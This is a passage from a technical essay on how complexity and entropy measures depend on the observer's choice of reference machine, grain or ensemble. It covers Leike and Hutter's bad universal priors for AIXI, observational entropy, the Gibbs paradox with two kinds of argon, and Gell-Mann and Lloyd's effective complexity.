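Late in his life, Solomonoff defended machine dependence, arguing that a reasoner's prior knowledge belongs in the choice of machine. This is persuasive for prediction, since a forecaster who knows meteorology should not start from the same assumptions as one who knows nothing. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to include such knowledge. The first is to give it to the machine as an extra input y and measure K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that produces x given y. The second is to place y before the data, as if it were an earlier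 observation. If y contains all of science, they argue, the combined string is so long that the choice of machine hardly affects the next prediction. Young's method lets the weights on the machines adjust to a set of observed strings, and its average excess error goes to zero as the set grows.

This argument is much less persuasive when complexity is the quantity to be maximised. If y contains the text of *Hamlet*, then the complexity of *Hamlet* given y is only a few bits, because the program just has to copy the text. A library would lose its complexity as its contents became known, and an agent could increase the complexity of everything around it by forgetting. A predictor can also correct a poor choice of machine by comparing its predictions with outcomes, but no outcome would show that someone had measured the complexity of *Hamlet* on the wrong machine.

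### What an agent does with a badly chosen machine

The dependence has its most dramatic effects on a quantity that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 as a universal measure of intelligence. They take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is a program that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, and a policy is a rule that fixes the agent's next action after any history. Write V(π, ν) for the total reward that policy π can expect in environment ν, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then

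Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments. Simple environments count for most, and the reference machine determines which ones are simple. Hutter had earlier defined an ideal agent, AIXI, which no computer can run exactly and which always takes the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. AIXI has the highest possible Υ on its own machine.

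In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how bad a choice of universal machine can be. They take any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and let ξ be the weighted mixture of all environments on an ordinary machine. They then construct a trap environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first deviation. A new mixture puts weight 1/2 on the trap and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Every environment still has some weight, so the new mixture also corresponds to a universal machine.

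An agent that uses the new mixture cannot discover that the trap is unlikely while it follows π, because the trap and ξ produce the same observations and the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of the trap. If the agent deviates, it can expect a reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, because only the ξ part of the mixture gives any reward. If it keeps following π, it can expect whatever ξ gives for π, and as long as that is more than 0.01, following π is the only optimal action. Leike and Hutter call the weights of the new mixture a dogmatic prior, because the agent follows an arbitrary policy as if it were dogma, to avoid punishment.

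An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible Υ on another. For any chosen margin, there is also a machine on which "do nothing" scores within that margin of the maximum. Even less is needed to change the ranking of two agents. Suppose 99 per cent of the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 for ever and any other first action leads to reward 1 for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

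Υ has no protection like the 2c rule for strings. Even if two machines differ by at most c bits in K, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of 2^c, which is 128 for 7 bits. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, no gap between two agents' scores can be large enough to guarantee the same ranking under both machines. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a related objection, that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score.

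Requiring short interpreters would exclude one of the rigged machines. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter build a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits, so that all policies are equally good. Their interpreter for running the ordinary machine on this one takes m bits, which is long when m is large.

The dogmatic machine is harder to dismiss. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths of the interpreters between it and the ordinary machine. Simulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 20 bits even if ε is one in a million. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes at most the length of the ordinary machine's shortest description of itself, plus the complexities of π and ε, plus a constant. If the policy π is "do nothing", it is about as simple as a policy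 can be. With a compact ordinary machine such as Tromp's, the total might then be only a few hundred bits, which Kolmogorov would have accepted as reasonable. So two machines can pass the test with respect to each other and still recommend entirely different behaviour. Leike and Hutter themselves object that the test only moves the choice to the reference machine, and Leike repeats the objection in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

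Avoiding weights does not work either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition does not depend on a choice of universal machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable environments count, so the criterion cannot rank policies. This is because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

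Later work has mostly accepted the dependence or tried to limit it. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the dependence could be useful, since there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, one could measure intelligence at chess by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments are easiest to program. This makes sense for measurement, but an agent told to maximise intelligence would still have to know which kind.

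The same paper argues for machines that treat reward and punishment symmetrically. On such a machine, with negative rewards allowed, if one agent reacts to rewards as another reacts to punishments, their scores are equal and opposite. An agent that ignores its rewards is its own mirror image, so it must score zero, and doing nothing can no longer earn the highest score. Still, many symmetric machines remain, and they can give chess as much weight as one likes. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats symmetry as a candidate for an inherently desirable property of a machine, but describes such properties as elusive and cites Müller's attempt as a sign of the difficulty. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* replaces the score with rules for comparing two agents, partly because the score depends on the machine. It offers several rules, so a choice remains.

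*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad universal priors among the reasons why AIXI may never come to act optimally. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, so it never tests the assumptions that came with its machine. One remedy is BayesExp, an agent that explores more and whose average performance approaches the optimum on any universal machine. However, it must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration also corrects only the agent's beliefs about its environment. The value of Υ for a given policy and the complexity of a string still depend on the machine, and no experiment could show an agent which machine was the right one.

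## Entropy and the choice of macrostates

Entropy depends on the observer's choice of grain. Describing every system exactly removes that choice, but the resulting quantity almost never changes, so nobody can maximise or minimise it.

### Entropy without a grain

Josiah Willard Gibbs defined the entropy of an ensemble of microstates by the formula that Shannon later applied to messages, S = −Σ p log p. Suppose a system is closed and its laws are deterministic and reversible, so that every microstate has exactly one successor and no two microstates share one. Each time step then only rearranges the probabilities among the microstates. If four microstates have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, the entropy is 1.5 bits both before and after the step, because the sum has the same terms.

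Liouville's theorem gives the same result for a gas, where positions and velocities vary continuously. The laws of motion can stretch and fold a region of possible states into thin threads, but they never change its volume. The exact, or fine-grained, Gibbs entropy of a closed gas is therefore constant. When a gas escapes from a bottle into a sealed room, however, its thermodynamic entropy rises, so the two quantities must differ away from equilibrium, as Xing (2017) points out in *Definitions and Evolutions of Statistical Entropy for Hamiltonian Systems*. John von Neumann's quantum version of the Gibbs entropy is constant too. In *Quantum coarse-grained entropy and thermalization in closed systems*, Šafránek, Deutsch and Aguirre (2018) quote his explanation that he had computed it for "an observer who can carry out all measurements that are possible in principle".

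Kolmogorov complexity does hardly better. Let x₀ be the exact state of a closed system, written as a finite string, and let x_t be its state t steps later. One can print x_t with a program made of three parts: a shortest program for x₀, a shortest program for the number t, and a fixed piece of code that applies the laws of motion t times. So

K(x_t) ≤ K(x₀) + K(t) + c,

where c is the length of the fixed code. Because the laws are reversible, another fixed piece of code can run them backwards from x_t to x₀, which gives K(x₀) ≤ K(x_t) + K(t) + c′. Apart from these constants, the complexity of the exact state can therefore never rise or fall by more than K(t).

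K(t) is tiny because, as with the number of zeros in a long row, it is at most log t + 2 log log t plus a constant (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023, *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*). For t = 10^100, the first term is about 332 bits and the second about 17, so K(t) is at most about 350 bits. The universe is only about 10^61 Planck times old (the Planck time is a natural candidate for the shortest meaningful interval), so 10^100 steps is a generous allowance. One bit is 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin (J/K), so 350 bits is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J/K. Warming a gram of water by one degree increases its entropy by more than 10^18 times that amount.

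The derivation fails if the laws are random. If every step involves a coin toss, a program for x_t must also contain the outcomes, so K can rise by one bit per toss and pass 350 bits after a few hundred steps. The bound also covers only the closed system as a whole. The complexity of one part, such as a library, can change enormously while that of the whole stays nearly fixed, but measuring only the library already means ignoring everything else, including the smoke if it burns. In a deterministic world, an agent told to keep the exact entropy of everything low could burn every library without noticeably worsening its score.

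### Boltzmann, Gibbs and observational entropy

Boltzmann's entropy, the logarithm of the number W of microstates in a macrostate, avoids this constancy because the system can move from a small macrostate into a larger one. But it depends on how we define the macrostates. Einstein complained that neither Boltzmann nor Planck had defined W. Xing's definition starts from a finite list of macroscopic quantities, such as energy, and groups microstates into cells within which these quantities differ by at most a small amount ε. Someone must choose both the list and ε. Xing sets ε by the resolution of the measuring apparatus, and would list every independent large-scale quantity that does not settle down within the time we can observe. Xing acknowledges that we are drawing the line between microscopic and macroscopic by hand.

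Gibbs's formula needs no macrostates, but the probabilities it uses may also depend on resolution. *Of dice and men. Subjective priors, gauge invariance, and nonequilibrium thermodynamics (2013)* gives the example of a die with one red, one green, one blue and three yellow faces. Someone who can see all six faces clearly gives each a probability of 1/6, so the entropy is log 6, or 2.58 bits. A very short-sighted person who sees only four colours may take the die for a tetrahedron and give each colour a probability of 1/4. Each yellow face then has a probability of 1/12, and the entropy is 2.40 bits. A few dozen throws would correct this mistake, because yellow would come up about half the time.

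A more recent quantity, observational entropy, contains both kinds of choice. Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues (2021), in *A brief introduction to observational entropy*, define it for a grain that divides the possible states into macrostates of sizes V₁, V₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

S = −Σ pᵢ log (pᵢ / Vᵢ) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log Vᵢ.

The first sum is the uncertainty about which macrostate a measurement would find. The second is the average Boltzmann entropy that would remain after the measurement. Suppose the coloured die lies on a table showing a four, which is yellow. For someone who can read the spots, only one microstate is possible and the entropy is 0. For someone who sees only colours, the macrostate "yellow" has three microstates and the entropy is log 3, or 1.58 bits. For someone in the next room who knows only that there is a die on the table, the single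 macrostate has six microstates and the entropy is log 6, or 2.58 bits.

*Basics of observational entropy* (Schindler, 2020) gives the general rule behind this sequence, which is that dividing macrostates further never raises the observational entropy. With the finest classical macrostates it equals the Gibbs entropy, and with a single macrostate it equals the logarithm of the total number of states. The formula also explains how entropy can rise under deterministic laws. If an ensemble starts by evenly filling one macrostate, the laws of motion soon stretch it into threads that pass through many. Its volume is unchanged, but an observer who sees only macrostates must now spread the probabilities over all the ones it passes through.

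The rule doesn't help when neither of two grains refines the other, as with colour and charge in Rovelli's box of balls.

A choice of grain can even hide a structure completely. *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, by the computer scientist Aaronson, gives the example of taking a string, however orderly, and replacing each 0 by 01 and each 1 by 10. Averaging neighbouring bits then gives equal numbers of 0s and 1s everywhere. Someone who knows the code can choose a better grain, but Aaronson observes that the rule for choosing it does not come from mathematics, and that we make it up from what we know of the system.

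### Two kinds of argon

The physicist Edwin Jaynes used a puzzle called the Gibbs paradox to show what this dependence means in a laboratory. Imagine two gases, argon A and argon B, that have been identical in every property chemists have measured. A wall divides a box into two halves of volume V, with one mole of A on the left and one mole of B on the right, both at 300 K and the same pressure. Anna believes there is only one kind of argon. Ben has found two membranes, one that lets only A through and one that lets only B through. Someone then slides out the wall.

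The number of ways to place N molecules of one gas in a volume V is proportional to V^N/N!. Each molecule's share of possible positions grows with V, and the division by N! reflects that swapping two molecules of the same gas produces nothing new. Anna counts one gas throughout. Before the wall goes, she has N molecules on each side, and afterwards 2N molecules in the whole box, so the number of microstates grows by a factor of

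[(2V)^(2N) / (2N)!] ÷ [V^N / N!]² = 2^(2N) (N!)² / (2N)! ≈ √(πN).

With N = 6.02 × 10²³ this is about 1.4 × 10¹², whose base-2 logarithm is 40 bits. These 40 bits arise because the number of molecules on each side can now fluctuate. They come to about 4 × 10⁻²² J/K, which no instrument would detect. For Anna there is no entropy of mixing.

Ben counts two gases, each now with twice the volume, so his number of microstates grows by a factor of 2^N for each gas, or 2^(2N) in all. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is 2N, so the entropy he calculates rises by 1.2 × 10²⁴ bits. In the usual units the increase is 2R ln 2, or 11.5 J/K, where R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/K per mole.

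The same disagreement arises when entropy is defined without counting microstates. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (Landsman, 2026) begins with Rudolf Clausius's original 1865 definition, in which a body's entropy changes by the heat it absorbs divided by its temperature, as long as the change is reversible. The definition requires a reversible route from the first state to the last. For Anna, sliding the wall out is reversible because she can slide it back and recover everything she can measure. It takes no heat, so the entropy change is zero. Ben's reversible route uses his membranes as pistons. Gas A pushes against the piston that B can pass through and expands slowly from V to 2V, doing RT ln 2 (about 1.73 kJ) of work and drawing the same amount of heat from the room. Gas B does the same on the other side. The total heat of about 3.46 kJ, divided by 300 K, again gives 11.5 J/K.

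If Ben acts before anyone removes the wall, he therefore gets about 3.5 kJ of work, enough to lift a 70 kg person five metres. If the gases mix first, he loses the chance and would have to do at least as much work to separate them.

Anna's predictions are correct for every experiment she can carry out. She and Ben both predict the right pressure, temperature, heat capacity and work from an ordinary piston. Only Ben's membranes could reveal the difference. If he hid them in a sealed machine and lent it to her, she would see 3.5 kJ of the room's heat turn into work while the gas returned to what she regards as its initial state. By her description, this would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Jaynes concluded that any list of macroscopic variables gives a valid thermodynamics as long as nobody manipulates a relevant variable missing from it.

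### Ignorance, means and physical coupling

Jaynes called entropy anthropomorphic, and Robertson and Prunkl's *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* (2023) collects similar remarks from others. James Clerk Maxwell held that confusion exists only in relation to a mind that perceives it, and Seth Lloyd calls entropy subjective because it is the information we lack.

Critics reply that human ignorance cannot make things happen, as Rovelli also argued with his cup of tea. The philosopher Karl Popper thought it absurd to say that pennies fall at random because we do not know their initial conditions. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, which defends Boltzmann against the charge of subjectivity, quotes Popper, agrees that irreversible events are fully objective, and recommends teaching the subject without words like "knowledge" and "observation".

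*Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics (2019)* gives an example in which the Gibbs entropy is wrong. A sealed room contains a battery-powered heater, and we don't know whether it is on. After ten minutes, the room's entropy is S₁ if the heater was off and a higher value, S₃, if it was on. If we give each case a probability of one half, the Gibbs entropy of our ensemble is the average of S₁ and S₃ plus one bit for not knowing which. No room has this entropy, because the air is either hot or not. Xing would nevertheless use an average of this kind whenever we don't know the macrostate. That average isn't the entropy of this room, though it may be the right figure for a gambler with many such rooms.

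The heater example is an argument against treating probabilities that express ignorance as part of a system's entropy. It does not apply to the two argons, because Anna and Ben both know everything they can measure, and their entropies differ because they use different macrostates.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who examined the charge of anthropomorphism in the 1970s, argued that entropy rises under almost any way of dividing up the microstates, so people's preference for one division cannot be what makes it rise. Schindler's survey supports this. In a closed system, observational entropy typically climbs to near its maximum and stays there for a long time, unless someone has chosen the division specially, for example by grouping states according to a conserved quantity. This is a good defence of the second law, but it covers only the direction of change. The size of the rise, and which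 of two boxes has more entropy, still depend on the division.

Wayne Myrvold has a more helpful way to describe the argon case. Adlam (2023), in *Are Entropy Bounds Epistemic?*, places him in a tradition that begins with Maxwell and treats thermodynamics as the study of how systems respond when someone manipulates a chosen set of variables. On this view, entropy is relative to the means available for measuring and manipulating a system. Myrvold thinks it misleading to call this subjective, because the limits on an agent's means are physical facts. Getting work from the two argons depends on having suitable membranes. If Ben learns that there are two argons but has no membranes, he gets no work. If suitable membranes form by accident in a rock, gas can push against them and do work even though nobody knows that there are two argons.

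The means available to observers change over time, however. Maxwell thought that only our clumsiness stopped us from reversing the growth of entropy by sorting fast molecules from slow ones, as his imaginary demon does. Robertson and Prunkl point out that we can now manipulate single molecules, yet the maximum efficiency of engines has not changed. They attribute this to an offsetting effect elsewhere. By Landauer's principle, for example, resetting one bit of memory produces at least one bit of entropy, so a demon that keeps records produces entropy when it erases them. Philosophers still dispute the proofs of that principle. Robertson and Prunkl conclude that thermodynamics is objective even though it is relative to resources, much as special relativity is objective even though it refers to observers.

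They also argue that probabilities from quantum mechanics can ground the distinction between heat and work without appeal to human minds. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, think this kind of argument misidentifies the source of the apparent subjectivity. They attribute it to the relational character of thermodynamic concepts, which would remain even if all the probabilities were objective. The argon example supports their view, since its 11.5 J/K depends on which pistons are present, whatever one thinks about probability.

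Rovelli's account does not require an agent, since anything that interacts with a system, whether a planet or a single ball, fixes the relevant variables. He does not accept that our usual variables are the natural ones, and remarks that "natural" is too often just what we are used to. Even the direction in which entropy rises may depend on how the system interacts with other things.

A simplified version of his example has a hundred balls moving about in a box. We call the fifty balls on the right at noon yellow and the fifty on the left at one o'clock red, so some balls may be both. Suppose an object responds only to how many yellow balls are on the right. At noon all fifty are there, which can happen in one way, and the other fifty balls may be anywhere, so the entropy is 50 bits. By one o'clock the yellow balls are spread about evenly between the two sides, which can happen in about 1.3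 × 10¹⁴ ways, so the entropy is about 97 bits. For an object that responds only to red balls, the entropy is about 97 bits at noon and 50 at one o'clock. Entropy therefore rises for one object and falls for the other, although the balls move in the same way.

Rovelli conjectures that a sufficiently complex universe always contains some subsystem relative to which entropy rises from a low value, and that creatures like us, who need memory and evolution, can exist only in such subsystems. The low entropy of the early universe might then depend on how we are coupled to it.

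Matusch (2024), in *Anthropic Selection for a Low-Entropy Past*, accepts that entropy depends on the grain but doubts that this can explain the low-entropy past. If a hundred boxes on different planets each hold 10,000 numbered particles in random positions, the first box has low entropy relative to a list of the particles that happen to be on its left side. In the other boxes, the particles on that list are spread over both halves. Finding order in every box requires a new list for each, so the description of the grain grows in proportion to the size of the world. Since astronomers find a low-entropy past everywhere they look, Matusch concludes that the universe must have started in a state with a short description. His model assumes discrete, deterministic and reversible laws, but the point about lists seems sound without them. A grain needs a long description to make a large random arrangement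 look orderly.

### Machine and grain in one formula

Ebtekar and Hutter work with a quantity, due to Péter Gács, that puts this chapter's free parameter and the universal machine side by side. For a state in cell x of a fixed grain, the algorithmic entropy is

S(x) = K(x) + log π(x),

where π(x) is the volume of the cell. The first term depends on the reference machine, and both depend on the grain. No ensemble appears, so the formula gives the heater room one entropy if the heater was on and another if it was off, whatever anyone believes.

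With a coarse grain, the second term, log π(x), dominates. Ebtekar and Hutter estimate that writing down a hundred macroscopic variables, each to a dozen significant figures, takes only a few kilobits. This is negligible compared with the roughly 10²⁴ bits of entropy in a mole of gas, so S(x) is almost exactly Boltzmann's entropy. With a very fine grain of equal cells, log π(x) is the same for every cell, and S(x) amounts to the Kolmogorov complexity of the positions and velocities to high precision.

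The choice between these grains affects the entropy assigned to a computer's memory. Two one-terabyte disks, one full of zeros and one full of random bits, may have the same temperature, pressure and chemical composition, and so the same Boltzmann entropy. If the grain distinguishes memory states, the random disk has about 8 × 10¹² bits more entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that this difference is physically real, because a suitable engine could extract work from a compressible string. At 300 K, the blank disk would yield at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ J.

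They also calculate how much the choice of machine matters. As a pessimistic case, they take two computers whose interpreters for one another compress to about 12 gibibytes, far larger than any interpreters they know of. The entropy of any system would still differ between the two computers by no more than 10⁻¹² J/K. Anna and Ben, who differ only in their grain, disagree by 11.5 J/K, more than ten trillion times as much.

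This holds for realistic machines, but a machine with the exact state of Ben's gas built into its hardware could make that state simple, just as V did for its coin tosses. Ebtekar and Hutter rule such machines out by imagining a microscopic control head, too small to contain a long string, on an infinite tape. The laws of physics may then limit which strings count as simple, but Ebtekar and Hutter say they have yet to make this argument rigorous. They also assume a grain whose cells evolve without memory of their past, which is one of several ways a system's dynamics might select a grain.

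### Negentropy and usable energy

Negentropy is the gap between a system's entropy and the highest entropy its constraints allow. Multiplied by the temperature of the surroundings, it gives the most work anyone could extract from the system as it moves to that highest entropy, provided its energy stays the same. Before the wall between the two argons is removed, the negentropy is 11.5 J/K for Ben, which gives his 3.5 kJ at 300 K, and practically zero for Anna.

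Negentropy depends on the constraints as much as on the grain. If the wall is welded in place and nothing can pass through it, each gas already fills all the space open to it, and the negentropy is zero for Ben too. For someone who can cut the weld, it is positive again. Adlam discusses an argument that the total number of a system's degrees of freedom limits its entropy under every grain, but an observer's own maximum can be lower than that limit. Rovelli's box with four balls, for instance, has 16 microstates, so no observer can assign it more than 4 bits. The largest macrostate of the observer who sees colours contains only 4 microstates, or 2 bits. That observer's most disordered box therefore has a negentropy of 2 bits measured from the shared limit and 0 measured from the observer's own maximum. In a mole of gas this discrepancy comes to a few dozen bits and can be ignored.

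For many practical purposes, then, negentropy is as objective as any other engineering quantity. People with the same equipment agree on it, and wanting more work from a tank of gas doesn't increase the amount they can get. Living things on Earth also share many of the ways they interact with the world. In Rovelli's example, the energy and frequency of light matter to the biosphere, but the exact phase of each photon, say, does not. The Earth emits about as much energy as it receives from the Sun, but at lower frequencies and so in many more photons. Described in terms of energy and frequency, its radiation therefore has a higher entropy than the incoming sunlight. Plants and power stations depend on that difference regardless of what anyone believes about it.

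Usable energy, measured relative to human means, is harder to defend as something to value for its own sake. Around 1900, glassmakers used uranium as a colouring. Half a century later engineers could run reactors on it, so the energy in the Earth's crust that people could use had risen enormously. That is an ordinary increase in wealth if the goal is energy people can use, but if the goal is order in the world itself, it is odd that an invention could create so much of it without changing the ore.

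We could avoid this by measuring negentropy relative to the most capable agent that physics allows, one who could discriminate between any two microstates and act on the difference. But this is von Neumann's observer, for whom the entropy of a closed system never rises. For such an agent, mixing the argons would destroy no negentropy, since the molecules' exact positions and velocities would still determine where each had come from. Real agents are part of the world and have finite memories, so they can't use most of that information. How much negentropy the mixing destroys therefore depends on which real agent we mean and what equipment they have.

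## Effective complexity and the choice of ensemble

A theory that values forests and libraries needs a measure that is low for random things, but entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are highest for them. Gell-Mann and Lloyd propose effective complexity as the measure closest to what people mean by complexity in ordinary conversation and in most scientific writing. The effective complexity of a thing is K(E), the Kolmogorov complexity of an ensemble E in which the thing is typical, so it depends on the choice of E. Gell-Mann and Lloyd's rule for choosing E removes most of this freedom, but under it almost everything is simple.

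### One string in three ensembles

Let x be a string of a million bits with exactly 100,000 1s, in positions that follow no pattern. Three ensembles that contain x are the set of all million-bit strings, the set of million-bit strings with exactly 100,000 1s, and the set that contains only x. If all members of an ensemble E are equally likely, its entropy H(E) is 1,000,000 bits for the first set, about 469,000 bits for the second, and 0 for the third. The second value is about 469,000 bits because there are about 2^469,000 ways to place 100,000 1s among a million positions.

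K(E) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probability of any given string in E. Ay, Müller and Szkoła made this definition precise in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008). They also required the program to compute the entropy H(E), because they found an ensemble whose probabilities are computable but whose entropy is not.

For the set of all million-bit strings, the program needs only some fixed instructions and the length, which takes about 29 bits. For the set of strings with 100,000 1s, it also needs the number of 1s, which takes about 25 more bits. For x alone, the program has to contain a description of x. The shortest is essentially its place in a list of all the strings with 100,000 1s, which takes about 469,000 bits. The table gives rounded figures in bits and leaves out the fixed instructions.

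| Ensemble | K(E) | H(E) | K(E) + H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All million-bit strings | 30 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Those with 100,000 1s | 55 | 469,000 | 469,000 |
| x alone | 469,000 | 0 | 469,000 |

Gell-Mann and Lloyd call the sum K(E) + H(E) the total information of the ensemble. It is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the ensemble and then identify a typical member. For x, using the set of all strings takes 531,000 more bits than necessary, because that ensemble does not reflect how rare 1s are. Using the ensemble that contains only x takes no extra bits, but it counts the position of every 1 as a regularity. The remaining ensemble puts the share of 1s into K(E) and their positions into H(E), which is presumably how most people would separate the regular from the random.

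### The rule for choosing an ensemble

Ay and colleagues motivate the rule with the example of a scientist who has some data and wants a theory of the random process that produced them. The theory should be simple, so K(E) should be small. It should also exclude many possibilities, so H(E) should be small too. A uniform distribution over a billion physical theories would be easy to describe but would explain almost nothing.

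The data should also be typical of what the theory predicts. Formally, x is typical of E if

E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1 + δ)),

where E(x) is the probability of x and δ is a small tolerance. Take the ensemble of a million tosses of a weighted coin that gives a 1 only 5 per cent of the time. Its entropy is about 286,000 bits, but the probability of our x, with its 10 per cent of 1s, is only about 2^(−499,000). So x is not typical of this ensemble unless δ is at least 0.74.

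But when all members of an ensemble are equally likely, each has a probability of exactly 2^(−H(E)) and passes the test. By this test, even a string of a million zeros is a typical member of the set of all million-bit strings. The test therefore excludes none of the three ensembles in the table, and they can be distinguished only by their total information.

The total information cannot be much less than K(x), because a description of E followed by the place of x in E is itself a program for x. Ay and colleagues prove that the total information of any ensemble in which x is typical is at least K(x)/(1 + δ), apart from an additive constant. The ensemble that contains only x always has total information within a constant of K(x). This trivial ensemble is therefore always at or very near the minimum, so minimising the total alone would not settle the choice.

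The rule therefore has two steps. The first keeps every ensemble E in which x is typical and whose total information is at most K(x) + Δ, where Δ is a small allowance of surplus bits. The second takes the smallest K(E) among these ensembles as the effective complexity of x.

In our example, the rule excludes the set of all million-bit strings because its total is 531,000 bits too high. It allows the other two ensembles, of which the set of strings with 100,000 1s has by far the smaller K(E). The effective complexity of x is therefore at most about 55 bits plus the fixed instructions. Without the rule, it could have been almost any value up to 469,000 bits. The observer still has to choose δ, Δ and the reference machine, but these choices leave much less freedom than choosing an ensemble for each string.

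### Why almost everything comes out simple

Gell-Mann and Lloyd recognised the rule's drawback, writing, "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2011) quote this remark in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* and work out how far it is true.

Nearly all strings have low effective complexity, provided Δ is large enough, because nearly all strings are incompressible. In the prefix version of K, the complexity of an n-bit string can reach about n + K(n), where K(n) covers the length. A string is r-incompressible if its complexity is within r bits of that maximum. The fraction of n-bit strings that fall further short is at most a constant times 2^(−r). The set of all n-bit strings has a K(E) of about K(n) and an entropy of n, so its total information is about n + K(n). This exceeds the complexity of an r-incompressible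 string by at most r bits plus a constant. If Δ is at least that large, the set qualifies as an ensemble for the string, and the effective complexity is at most about log n + 2 log log n. For a million coin tosses, this bound is about 29 bits.

This is what Gell-Mann and Lloyd wanted for coin tosses, but the 2011 paper extends the result to stationary processes, which are random sources whose statistics do not change over time and which can have a great deal of structure. Examples are a weighted coin and a source in which the chance of a 1 depends in some elaborate way on the previous thousand bits. Ay and colleagues prove that, if the allowance Δ grows in proportion to the output's length n, almost every sufficiently long output of any such process has an effective complexity of only about log n.

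The proof uses the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a compression method that finds repetitions without any prior knowledge of the source. The ensemble is the set of all n-bit strings that the algorithm compresses to less than some fraction r of their length. A short program can describe this set, because it needs only n, r and the algorithm. The set has at most 2^(rn) members. If r is slightly above the process's entropy per bit, almost every long output of the process belongs to the set, and the total information is only slightly larger than K(x). Only the process's entropy per bit matters, so the measure captures none of its other structure, even if the process would take a billion pages to describe.

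However, an allowance of 1 per cent of the length would be 10,000 bits for a string of a million bits, so the rule could miss any regularity that saves less than that. With a fixed Δ, by contrast, an ensemble that specified the structure of the process might be the only one to qualify, and its K(E) could be large.

The remark about "every entity" is also false if taken literally. In their earlier paper, Ay and colleagues prove that for every length n there is a string whose effective complexity is close to n. If δ is 0, the shortfall is at most log n + 2 log log n plus a constant that depends on Δ. They build on a theorem by Péter Gács, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi about strings that are atypical of every set with a short description. Such strings also have enormous logical depth if they meet a mild technical condition. But they are rare, and the theorem proves that they exist without showing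 how to find one.

### What prior knowledge adds

To get larger values for ordinary things, Gell-Mann and Lloyd restrict the ensembles that the rule may consider. The restriction expresses what someone knows about the object or thinks is important about it. Ay and colleagues add it to the definition as a set C of permitted ensembles, and minimise K(E) only within C. A minimum over fewer ensembles cannot be lower, so the restriction either raises the effective complexity or leaves it unchanged.

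In one example, a scientist wants a theory of the present state of the universe. She thinks it important that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, is about 1/137, so she accepts only ensembles in which its expected value is near that figure. A colleague who regards the value as an accident accepts more ensembles, and will tend to find a lower effective complexity for the same universe. In another example, a physicist has measured the microscopic state of a gas in a box, but also knows its temperature and energy from the way the laboratory works, and requires the ensemble to agree with them. The physicist's constraint is based on facts about how the gas came about, whereas the first scientist's is based on what she thinks needs explaining, but both enter the formula in the same way. The 2011 paper describes the prior knowledge behind such restrictions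 as "subjective to the observer".

Suppose someone cares about the first 1,000 tosses in a record of a million, perhaps because they decided a lottery, and so accepts only ensembles whose members all begin with those 1,000 bits. The simplest such ensemble is the set of all million-bit strings with that beginning. Its entropy is 999,000 bits, and its K(E) is about 1,000 bits more than that of the unrestricted set, because the program has to spell out the beginning. The restriction moves 1,000 bits from H(E) to K(E) without changing the total information, and it raises the effective complexity of the record from about 30 bits to about 1,030.

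Ay and colleagues give a general bound for this. Let K(C) be the length of the shortest program that checks whether a string satisfies the constraints. If the constraints are reasonably well behaved and Δ is large enough to allow for K(C), an incompressible string that satisfies the constraints has an effective complexity of at most about log n + K(C). For such strings, any effective complexity beyond the first few dozen bits comes from the constraints. An agent that aimed to increase effective complexity could do so by judging more of the coin tosses important.

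Something similar probably happens with books. If no program can compress the bit or so per character that Kolmogorov reported for literary texts, those bits count as random. *Hamlet* would then be a typical member of a large set of plays in similar English, and its effective complexity would be roughly the length of a description of that kind of English. The plot would mostly be incidental unless the observer restricted the ensemble to plays in which a prince puts off avenging his father.

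### Sophistication and its cutoff

Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel defined in the 1980s from an idea of Kolmogorov's, applies much the same rule to sets. Let S be a set that contains x, and let K(S) be the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and then halts. The sophistication of x at cutoff c is the smallest K(S) among all the sets for which

K(S) + log |S| ≤ K(x) + c,

where |S| is the number of members. The left side is the total information again, and c plays the part of Δ. Ay and colleagues show that one can replace the best ensemble for a string by a set at the cost of a few extra bits, so the two measures nearly agree.

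*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) praises sophistication because its definition separates interesting information from random information. Other measures need a person to separate them, for instance by blurring an image to remove incidental detail, which amounts to choosing the ensemble.

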